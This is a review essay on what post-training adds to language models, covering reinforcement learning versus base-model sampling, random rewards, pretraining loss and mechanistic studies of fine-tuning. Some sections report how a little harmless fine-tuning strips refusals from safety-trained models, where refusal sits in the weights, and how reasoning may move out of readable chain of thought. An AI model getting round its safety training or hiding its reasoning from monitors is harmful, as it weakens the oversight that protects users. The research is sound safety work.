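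Mao and colleagues found that two checkpoints of OLMo-2, both scoring 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems, improved by very different amounts after the same reinforcement learning. The best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. An ordinary test beforehand would have missed this difference, but sampling many answers to each problem might have revealed it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that checkpoints with a higher pass@k (the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct) before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterward too.

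Mao and colleagues also tried assigning rewards at random, to keep training from teaching the model the answers. Early in pretraining, the model barely improved even with correct rewards. Later in pretraining, correct rewards worked well but random ones did little. Once mid-training began, some runs improved greatly with random rewards. In one experiment, the prompts contained instructions for solving a maths problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. The best of 32 runs still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instructions, no run rose above 23%.

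Neither the rewards nor the prompts contained any arithmetic, so most of what made the improvement possible must already have been in the model. But the average effect is much smaller than the best runs suggest. In one set of 16 runs that started at 13.5%, the best finished at 57%, while the average gain was 13.7 points. Picking the best of 32 runs by test score also introduces up to five bits of information about correctness, which random rewards were supposed to exclude. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, but enough to identify the run in which chance reinforced the right habits.

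### Capabilities that fade before release

Recording only when a capability first appears leaves out whether the model keeps it. Baherwani and colleagues found that once a Pythia model had solved one of their tasks, it kept solving it. But *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that the Pythia model with 70 million parameters partly lost induction late in training, with its score on one measure falling from 0.93 to 0.36.

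Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) studies models that match images to text. The researchers fine-tuned these models on photographs labelled with names, and in some cases also descriptions, and repeatedly tested whether the models could match photographs to descriptions that left out the name. For each run, they treated the checkpoint that was best at matching photographs to names as the one a developer would deploy.

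One model was fine-tuned on bird photographs labelled only with species names. Its score at matching descriptions rose from about 14% to at least 15.6% on kinds of bird not in its training data, but that gain had essentially disappeared by the deployed checkpoint. Anyone who compared only the original and deployed models would have concluded that fine-tuning never improved this ability.

Across six models and four ways of fine-tuning, performance on subjects outside the training data peaked before the deployed checkpoint in 65 of 72 cases. It typically fell by only 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points after the peak. Some early peaks would occur by chance, because measurements are noisy and the highest one often isn't from the deployed checkpoint. But on the subjects the models had trained on, only 11 of 24 peaks came early, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Each case is a single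 training run, so the individual results are uncertain.

A weak final score therefore doesn't show that a model never learned something, or that it has lost everything it learned. In the run that Onda and colleagues examined most closely, the model could still separate the classes well from the images alone, but it had become worse at matching images to the right descriptions. For models fine-tuned without the researchers' special training method, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones recovered part of the lost performance.

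## Comparing released models with their base versions

Most developers keep their checkpoints private, but many release both a base model and its post-trained version. Anyone can download the two and give them the same problems, which is the most direct way to see what post-training changed in a released model. The best-known study of this kind found that reinforcement learning had mostly made models more reliable at problems their base models could already solve.

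### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For mathematics, they used three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Training started directly from the base models, without supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only correct final answers. Both versions of each model received the same prompts, without worked examples, and made 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem. The six tests ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong school students.

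The trained models did much better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest Qwen base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for high AIME scores, initially led their base models by nearly 30 points but also fell behind as attempts increased.

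The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on a test. Training raises this to 50% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, while pass@256 drops from 92% to 50%.

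On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, a model that had already been through instruction training solved 23. A version with further reinforcement learning solved 20, including only one that the earlier model had not solved.

For contrast, Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It clearly outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts they allowed. They conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, while current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can do.

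That conclusion is a little stronger than their data support. They compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models did slightly better than the base model at 256 attempts. The largest lead was about six problems, which is hardly evidence of a new capability. It is safer to conclude that these training runs expanded the set of solvable problems very little and often shrank it.

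Their evidence about the reasoning itself is more limited. They took two AIME problems, collected 16 answers to each from both versions of the model, and measured how well the base model predicted each answer, token by token. The trained model's answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. But an average over tokens can hide a single crucial step that the trained model has learned to take and the base model almost never would. If the base model gives one step in a 1,000-token solution a one-in-a-million chance, and the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same, the average log-probability per token falls by only about 0.014.

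### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would, on average, produce at least one correct answer on about 64% of the problems, so a base model's success with that many attempts might owe little to reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On the grade-school test, the base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound solution. The trained model had a sound solution to 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found that the base model had a sound solution to five of six problems and the trained model to four of six. The numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that the base model guessed more.

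Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and use another language model to check the reasoning. By this standard, DAPO-32B kept its lead over its base model on AIME problems even at 1,024 attempts. On easier tests, the advantage was much less clear.

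The stricter standard better matches what people mean by solving a problem, although it depends on how accurately the model doing the checking grades solutions. Guessing probably inflates the base models' AIME scores, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing in programming, where solutions have to pass a set of tests, which a guess almost never does.

### Longer training

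Another reply is that Yue and colleagues studied short training runs. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded reliably. The model generally improved most on the tasks where it had started out weakest.

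The variety of problems may matter more than the number of training steps. More steps alone can't be the reason, since pass@256 in the table above keeps falling as training goes on, and pretraining had probably covered the logic puzzles less well than mathematics and code. This explanation would fit the controlled experiments on small models. But ProRL was among the models that Wu and colleagues found to have lost more solvable questions than they gained, so a model can learn to solve new kinds of puzzle and still be able to solve fewer problems overall.

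The penalty for drifting from the base model doesn't reliably protect against this loss. Yue and colleagues left it out of their main runs. When they added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 became much lower, even though the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Making 32 attempts at each problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take reasoning beyond the base model. That would fit the small-model results, where training worked best on problems slightly too hard for the model.

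### Similar gains from sampling and from random rewards

If the base model already has the ability, there should be a way to get good answers from it without training and without an answer key. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found one. They sample from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution over whole answers,

$$p_\alpha(y)=\frac{p_0(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}p_0(y')^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha>1.$$

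Suppose the correct solution has a probability of 2% and there are 98 wrong ones with 1% each. With $\alpha=4$, the correct solution has 16 times the weight of each wrong one, and its probability rises to $16/(16+98)$, or 14%. Making the model favour its most likely next token has a different effect, because a likely first token can lead to a poor solution. Nobody can calculate the sum over all answers, so Karan and Du's procedure repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and compares probabilities to decide whether to keep the change.

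With this method, base models came close to the versions trained with reinforcement learning on single attempts at mathematics problems and sometimes beat them on other tasks, though each answer took much more computing. This is better evidence about elicitation than pass@k, because no checker picks out the right answer. The method works only when correct solutions are individually more probable than wrong ones, so a failure would be weak evidence about whether the base model had the ability.

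In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried no information about correctness. Random rewards raised its score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers. Most of the gain from random rewards must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues point to its tendency to write out computer code while reasoning, without running it. Qwen's answers were more often right when they included code, and training made it include code more often.

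The same rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. Much of the evidence in the wider dispute comes from Qwen models, including most of the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues. The apparent general effects of reinforcement learning may therefore partly reflect what Alibaba, Qwen's developer, put into that one family of models.

### What the base version already contains

Alibaba hasn't published that training data. It may have included worked solutions written by a stronger model, which would be a form of distillation. Even if comparing the versions shows that the last stage of training added little, it doesn't establish that the rest came from pretraining on raw text.

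This worry isn't just theoretical, since Olmo 3's mid-training data includes instructions and thinking traces. Several of the "base" models in the dispute also aren't base models. ProRL and one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested each started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other programming model they tested started from a version of Qwen trained to follow instructions.

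Comparing the models at one attempt is also biased, this time against the base model. Yue and colleagues left out worked examples to keep the prompts equal, and report that base models then often gave badly formatted or nonsensical replies. Part of Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH500 therefore came from learning how to present an answer. A few examples in the prompt would probably have closed some of the gap.

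### Adding a small model's fine-tuning to a large model

Comparing two versions of a model shows the total effect of post-training. An older method, emulated fine-tuning, goes a step further by taking the effect from one model and applying it to another. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. At each token, they combine three models:

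$$\tilde p(y_t)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p_0^{\text{large}}(y_t)\;\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}}(y_t)}{p_0^{\text{small}}(y_t)}.$$

Every probability is conditional on the prompt and the text so far, and $Z$ makes the results sum to one. The fraction measures how much fine-tuning changed the small model's preference for a token. It corresponds to $e^{r/\beta}$ in the reweighting formula, except that the reward is inferred from a fine-tuned model instead of chosen in advance.

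Suppose fine-tuning a small model raised its chance of refusing from 10% to 90%, and treat each kind of reply as a single token. The fraction is then 9 for a refusal and 1/9 for any other reply. If the large base model gives 50% to a correct answer, 40% to a wrong one and 10% to a refusal, multiplying these by the fraction gives 5.6%, 4.4% and 90%. When the combined model does answer, it is right as often as the large base model was. In this idealised case, the constraint comes from the small pair and the capability from the large base model.

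Mitchell and colleagues applied the method to chat fine-tuning rather than refusals. They combined a small model's fine-tuning with a large base model, and a large model's fine-tuning with a small base model. A larger base model mainly made the answers more factual, and fine-tuning from a larger model mainly made them more helpful. These results fit the usual view that knowledge comes from pretraining and manner from post-training. The experiment is more informative than a before-and-after comparison because it varies the model size for each stage separately.

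The formula also assumes that the base model and fine-tuning do not interact on a logarithmic scale, where the product becomes a sum with one term for each. Where the method imitates a fine-tuned large model well, the interaction must be small. It may not be small for reasoning, since reinforcement learning can reinforce solutions in a large model that a small one never finds, and comparing the small pair would not reveal them. The models also need the same vocabulary, which in practice tends to restrict the method to a single model family.

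### What thousands of models reach

With enough released models, researchers can look for regularities across families. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built scaling laws from about 100 public models without training any of their own. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones to estimate what score a developer can expect after post-training, given the computing used for pretraining.

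They don't average over models, because the average includes many that their developers fine-tuned badly or for something else. They estimate the score that only 2% of models with the same pretraining compute exceed, and describe it with an S-shaped curve,

$$q(z)=y_0+L\,\sigma(a+bz),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, $y_0$ is the floor, $L$ is the distance from floor to ceiling, and $a$ and $b$ set where the curve rises and how steeply. At $10^{24}$ operations, enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model on roughly 13 trillion tokens, the curve gives scores of 83% on IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), 54% on the hardest level of MATH, and 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

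The comparison with base models is the most useful part for separating the effects of training stages. Base models score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Post-training evidently changes mathematics and instruction-following scores much more. The scores alone don't show whether post-training creates those abilities or ordinary testing of base models misses more of them.

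A larger base model sometimes scored lower than a smaller one, while the best post-trained scores rose much more steadily with compute. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that compute predicts a model's potential better than its raw scores do. This is reasonable if base models often fail for superficial reasons that good post-training removes, such as the format of a question.

To test whether the curves last, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and applied them to models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the main exception, because new models kept exceeding the old limit. Taking compute into account reduced the average error on later models only from 3.6 points, for a flat line, to 2.2. In a separate fit, which used model size and release date, the attainable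 score for 13-billion-parameter models rose between the earliest and latest models from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

Longer pretraining, better data, reinforcement learning, or distillation from larger models can each cause such a rise at a fixed size. Distillation is a particular problem for this method because the teacher's compute isn't counted in the student's total, so the student's own pretraining can seem to have contributed far more than it did.

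### Practising for the test

Developers also train their models on the kinds of question found in well-known tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions on many subjects to the training data, which would improve the model's score on MMLU. This doesn't require the actual test questions, so it isn't cheating in the way that memorising answers would be.

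"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" reports that models released after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same compute on MMLU and on grade-school mathematics. To test how much of this advantage came from training on similar questions, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same relevant questions before evaluating it. The newer models' advantage essentially disappeared. After fine-tuning, performance also improved more smoothly with scale, and the improvement was visible in smaller models, so some apparent jumps in ability may reflect which models had already trained on similar questions.

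This is a good way to make the comparison fair, and it suggests that the old models were about as capable as the new ones on these tasks after a little extra fine-tuning. But a short round of fine-tuning may not bring a model level with one that has already trained on a very large number of practice questions.

To look for a related problem in leading models, Zhang and colleagues used MATH500 scores to predict scores on the 2025 AIME competition, then checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better than predicted, but the difference could easily be chance ($p=0.15$). This is some reassurance that models hadn't memorised those particular problems. The test is weak at detecting broader practice, though, because training a model on competition mathematics in general will raise both scores together, and the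 prediction will still hold.

### Loss before post-training

Pretraining loss, which developers also call log-perplexity, measures a model without using tests. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each actual next token. Refusal training, system prompts and output filters come after pretraining, so they cannot affect it.

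In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

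These small differences compound over many tokens. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 40% to 47%. Over 100 tokens, that makes the correct text about three million times as probable.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. One explanation, argued by the LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years and then applied all the accumulated progress at once. On that account, the acceleration reflects OpenAI's difficulties as much as any change in how fast the field advances.

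The flat part of the curve is more relevant to post-training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss, and credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to post-training and reasoning models. Anthropic's capability index, which scores finished models, supports this. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

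| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) likewise had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. That is very likely right, but the released models differ in other ways too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Even if reinforcement learning produced the whole gain, the index can't show whether the training created abilities or made rare successes common. Outside researchers can't settle that by sampling GPT-4o's base model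 a thousand times, because OpenAI hasn't released it.

The flatness might also be partly an artefact of OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Don't Worry About the Vase* raises the concern that the figures don't correct for this change. If each new token covered 5% more text, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal about 0.861 per old one, and GPT-4o would be clearly better than GPT-4, which had a loss of 0.91. Comparisons between companies have the same problem, because companies use different tokenizers and test on different code.

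### What the loss leaves out

The loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do, because it is an average over every token in the sample, and most of those tokens are routine. If 1% of the tokens depend on some skill, a model can do much worse on them, with a loss one unit higher on each, and its average loss will be only 0.01 higher. Veličković (2026) gives evidence against blindly trusting perplexity even for choosing between models. A test result can also depend on things the loss ignores, such as how probability is divided among the wrong options. If a model raises its probability for the right option from 30% to 40%, its loss improves, but if one wrong option rises from 25% to 45% at the same time, the model now picks the wrong answer.

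The choice of test text matters most when loss is used to study constraints. Any filtering of the pretraining data has already affected the base model. A developer could remove nearly all the chemistry from a model's training text and see almost no change in its loss on computer code. Finding a filter's effect requires measuring loss on the filtered subject, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine.

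Loss also measures only what a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and according to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that written-out reasoning doesn't lower it. This may be why OpenAI's progress on loss accelerated in 2026 while two indices of overall capability showed no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gains a lot from writing out its reasoning can score well on an index despite a mediocre loss.

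An OpenAI study by Wang and others, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It found that the ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. As base models improve, some of the reasoning that reasoning models now write out may therefore move inside the network, where someone reading the output can't follow it.

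## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

Researchers have to look at what the network computes to find out whether refusal training leaves a capability intact, with a separate part of the network holding it back. Studies of small networks doing artificial tasks gave an early account of what they might find.

### Counting letters

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, considered whether fine-tuning deletes a capability, leaves it in place and transforms its output, or strengthens a different capability that takes over. They tested this on small transformers. For some, they wrote a short program and used a tool called Tracr to translate it directly into weights, so they knew exactly what the network computed before fine-tuning. They trained the others in the usual way, on strings of letters generated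 by an artificial grammar, to do tasks such as counting how often a letter appears.

In the main experiment, a network learned to count the a's in a string and was then fine-tuned to count the b's. The researchers planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by giving strings exactly one more b than a. On those strings, a network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. The researchers tested for this shortcut using strings without the pattern. Given four a's and nine b's, a network that uses the shortcut answers 5 instead of 9.

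Networks that had rarely counted b's in pretraining tended to use the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*. If $f(x)$ is the output of the old capability, the fine-tuned network computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is a small transformation such as adding one.

Under one definition, a network has a capability if a linear formula can compute the right result from the activity of at least one layer, for every input of the relevant kind. A capability in this sense can survive without affecting the output, so it is a weaker notion than reliable performance.

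Their most persuasive evidence comes from pruning, or deleting parts of a network. They searched for the neurons (individual units) that most interfered with counting a's. Deleting only 5 to 15 of them restored the old ability, and performance on the new task fell. Deleting so few neurons can hardly create a method for counting, so the method must have survived fine-tuning.

They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a layer's activity. In most settings, a probe could still read the number of a's from a network that no longer output it. They then retrained the networks on the original task. Where pretraining had included plenty of b-counting, the old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. Where it had included very little, the ability took about 3,000 steps to return, only a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a network that had learned to count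 b's from the start.

The result also depended on gentle fine-tuning, with learning rates a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining average. At the higher rate, the probes sometimes did worse, and a compiled network could stop attending to the a's if the data offered no shortcut. The experiments therefore show that light fine-tuning tends to reuse an old capability when that is enough to solve the new task, but they don't show that fine-tuning always leaves capabilities intact.

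A test with children's stories is closer to a real constraint. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. They compared these models with one that had never seen a twist. Two of the fine-tuned models and the comparison model all started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned models reached 56% and 44%, and the comparison model reached 31%. After 3,000 steps, all three were at 75% or more. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only about 16 stories. The faster relearning is believable, but the sizes of the gaps are very uncertain.

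### Where the layers change

If fine-tuning mostly adds a wrapper, the early and middle layers of larger models should change little. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions in the OLMo 2 family (1 to 32 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. They measured how similarly the two versions represent the same texts, on a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement. In the largest model, similarity stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the last layer's weights changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

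Part of the drop in similarity is expected, because a change in one layer alters the input to every layer after it. Differences can therefore build up with depth even where the later weights haven't changed.

The last layers were also a poor place to concentrate training. When Zhao and colleagues put adapters in only one of the middle fifths of the 7-billion-parameter model's layers, it scored 37.5% on grade-school word problems, compared with 28% when they spread about the same number of trainable parameters over all the layers. In the smallest model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. The best arrangement varied with model size, and picking the best of several exaggerates the gain. Even so, the layers that change most during ordinary fine-tuning are evidently not the ones where training helps most.

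### When refusals disappear

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which safety training seems to come off like a wrapper. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B until the models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After further training on just 100 ordinary, harmless examples, the models complied with 60% to 86% of those requests.

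To find out whether the tendency to refuse had gone, they used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the activity of an earlier layer to show which next tokens score highest at that layer. At each layer, they took the highest score among words that begin a refusal and subtracted the highest score among words that begin a compliant answer. In the safe model, this margin became positive near the output. After the harmless training, the tendency to refuse remained, with refusal words still gaining strength through the middle and late layers, but the compliant words gained sooner and ended higher.

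*Activation patching* tests whether a difference in internal activity causes a difference in behaviour. The researcher gives both models the same prompt, copies the activity at one layer of the safe model into the same place in the damaged model, and lets the damaged model finish its computation. If $m$ is the final margin between refusal and compliance, the effect of patching layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{effect}(\ell)=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}(\ell)-m_{\text{damaged}}}{m_{\text{safe}}-m_{\text{damaged}}}.$$

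Suppose the margin is −2 in the damaged model and 6 in the safe one. If patching a layer raises the damaged model's margin to 0, the effect is 25%, because the patch closes 2 points of the 8-point gap. Guo and colleagues found an effect of 96.9% at the last layer and concluded that the computation there is the main cause of the change.

That number is much weaker evidence than it looks. After the last layer, the network only rescales the activity and converts it into token scores, so copying the safe model's activity at that point nearly copies its answer. Almost any difference between two models would give a figure near 100% there, wherever in the network it arose. The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative, because they suggest the damaged model's later layers can override a safe state they receive. But the researchers patched only the position where the reply begins, so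 later layers could still draw on unpatched activity from the rest of the prompt.

Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly small changes to the weights affect the probability of a refusal. In one set of last-layer weights, this sensitivity rose about 11-fold after the harmless training, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. Some increase is expected when refusals become unlikely, but sensitivity fell in the middle layers, so the change seems to be concentrated near the output.

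Training on ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero. This is consistent with the signal having survived, but the evidence would be stronger if a model that had never learned to refuse needed many more examples. Besides removing refusals, the harmless training lowered one Llama model's MMLU score from 63% to 47%, while the corresponding Qwen model's score fell only from 74% to 69%. The constraint was more fragile than the models' general knowledge, but at least in Llama, the training that removed the constraint also substantially reduced that knowledge.

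### From reading a signal to explaining it

If a probe can detect from layer 15 whether a prompt is dangerous, that layer contains the information in a form that a simple formula can extract, at least for prompts like those in the test. This doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the information, because the researcher trained the probe to find it and later layers may not do the same.

To show that the network uses a pattern in its activity, a researcher has to change that activity and see whether the behaviour changes. If patching layer 15 restores a refusal, something in the patched activity matters for refusing that prompt. The same activity may also matter for answering history questions, so the researcher has to test unrelated tasks before calling it a refusal mechanism. The result also doesn't show that safety training changed layer 15, because the activity there depends on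 the earlier layers.

The letter-counting networks show how easy it is to misread a probe. A network that adds one to the number of a's still has to compute that number, so the probe detected information that the network was still using, but for a new purpose. Jain and colleagues used several methods because each has known pitfalls.

### Moving refusal from one model to another

Copying weights instead of activity gives more direct evidence of where training changed the network. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used two pairs of models with the same architecture. One model in each pair had safety training and the other did not. They copied selected weights from the safer model into the other and counted refusals. Their largest test used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 100 harmful prompts that the safer version refused and the original answered.

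A transformer layer has attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens, and feed-forward weights, which process each token separately. Copying all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. Some of this difference may be because models of this type have several times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights.

Zong and colleagues then copied the feed-forward weights in seven blocks of four layers each. The most effective block, layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero), produced only 13 refusals, and another produced 11. When they added blocks in the most effective order, the total reached 64 with six blocks and fell to 61 with all seven. The blocks' contributions interact, as those of training stages do, so no block has a fixed share of the refusals.

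The copied weights also made the model refuse some harmless prompts. With all the feed-forward weights copied, it refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts chosen to test for this problem. With only those from layers 8 to 11 copied, it refused just one, but it also refused few harmful prompts.

The importance of layers 8 to 11 seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' emphasis on the last layers. The middle layers may help determine whether the model refuses, while the last layers turn that decision into words. Harmless fine-tuning could then disrupt the last step and leave the earlier ones working. Nobody has tested this on a single model, and the two studies used different models and safety training.

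### Refusing for lack of knowledge

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for differences between refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals for safety reasons. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked for information the model couldn't have, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asked for something it shouldn't provide. Each of these was paired with a similar prompt that the model could properly answer. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with versions of each that they had trained further to give both types of refusal.

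According to earlier work that Son and colleagues review, refusal often depends on a few directions in a network's internal activity, which are patterns of activity across many units. Son and colleagues calculated a direction for each type of refusal by subtracting the average activity for answerable prompts from the average for refused ones. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This layer was a quarter to halfway through the network, roughly the same depth as the most effective block in Zong and colleagues' experiments.

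A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The two types became clearly distinct only in the last layers, where knowledge refusals were associated with words about uncertainty and safety refusals with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues propose that a model first selects a refusal and then the reason for it. The late difference could also reflect little more than the words the model is about to produce.

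This is some evidence that looking inside a network could help to distinguish a model that can't answer from one that won't. It doesn't solve the chemistry problem, though, because each matched prompt was designed to have only one reason for refusal, while a question can be both dangerous and beyond the model's knowledge. A model might refuse for safety reasons without ever retrieving the chemistry, and its activity would then show why it refused but not whether it could have answered.

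### No region reserved for safety

If safety training occupied its own region, developers could protect that region during later fine-tuning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the directions in which the difference was largest. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful replies, keeping only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

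The directions that alignment had changed most made both kinds of training more effective than random directions did. The researchers next trained on data that was 20% harmful and 80% mathematics, and removed the part of the update that lay along these directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but the mathematics score fell faster. These directions were evidently important for learning in general, with no special connection to safety.

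Ponkshe and colleagues also compared internal activity on harmful and useful prompts and found that it occupied overlapping sets of directions. They conclude that safety isn't linearly separable in these models, but the overlap doesn't establish that. If every harmful prompt gave a value of +1 along some line and every useful prompt gave −1, the two groups would occupy the same line, and a threshold would still separate them perfectly. Their finding is therefore compatible with a direction that predicts refusals. They do show that any such direction lies among others that the model uses for ordinary work, so erasing a whole region is likely to damage both refusals and ordinary work.

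### New work for existing heads

Post-training for reasoning gives the strongest reason to doubt that fine-tuning only adds wrappers. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compares circuits, the sets of components that most affect a model's output on a task, before and after such training. It reports that new attention heads emerge. A transformer has a fixed number of heads, so these are existing heads that began to matter for the task.

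Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on written-out reasoning added many attention heads to the circuit, about half of them within 100 steps, and most stayed there. Reinforcement learning added fewer heads, and these entered and left the circuit as the reward changed. In distilled models, about two thirds of the base model's heads remained active alongside the new ones. These results fit the evidence from repeated sampling that distillation adds more to a model than reinforcement learning usually does.

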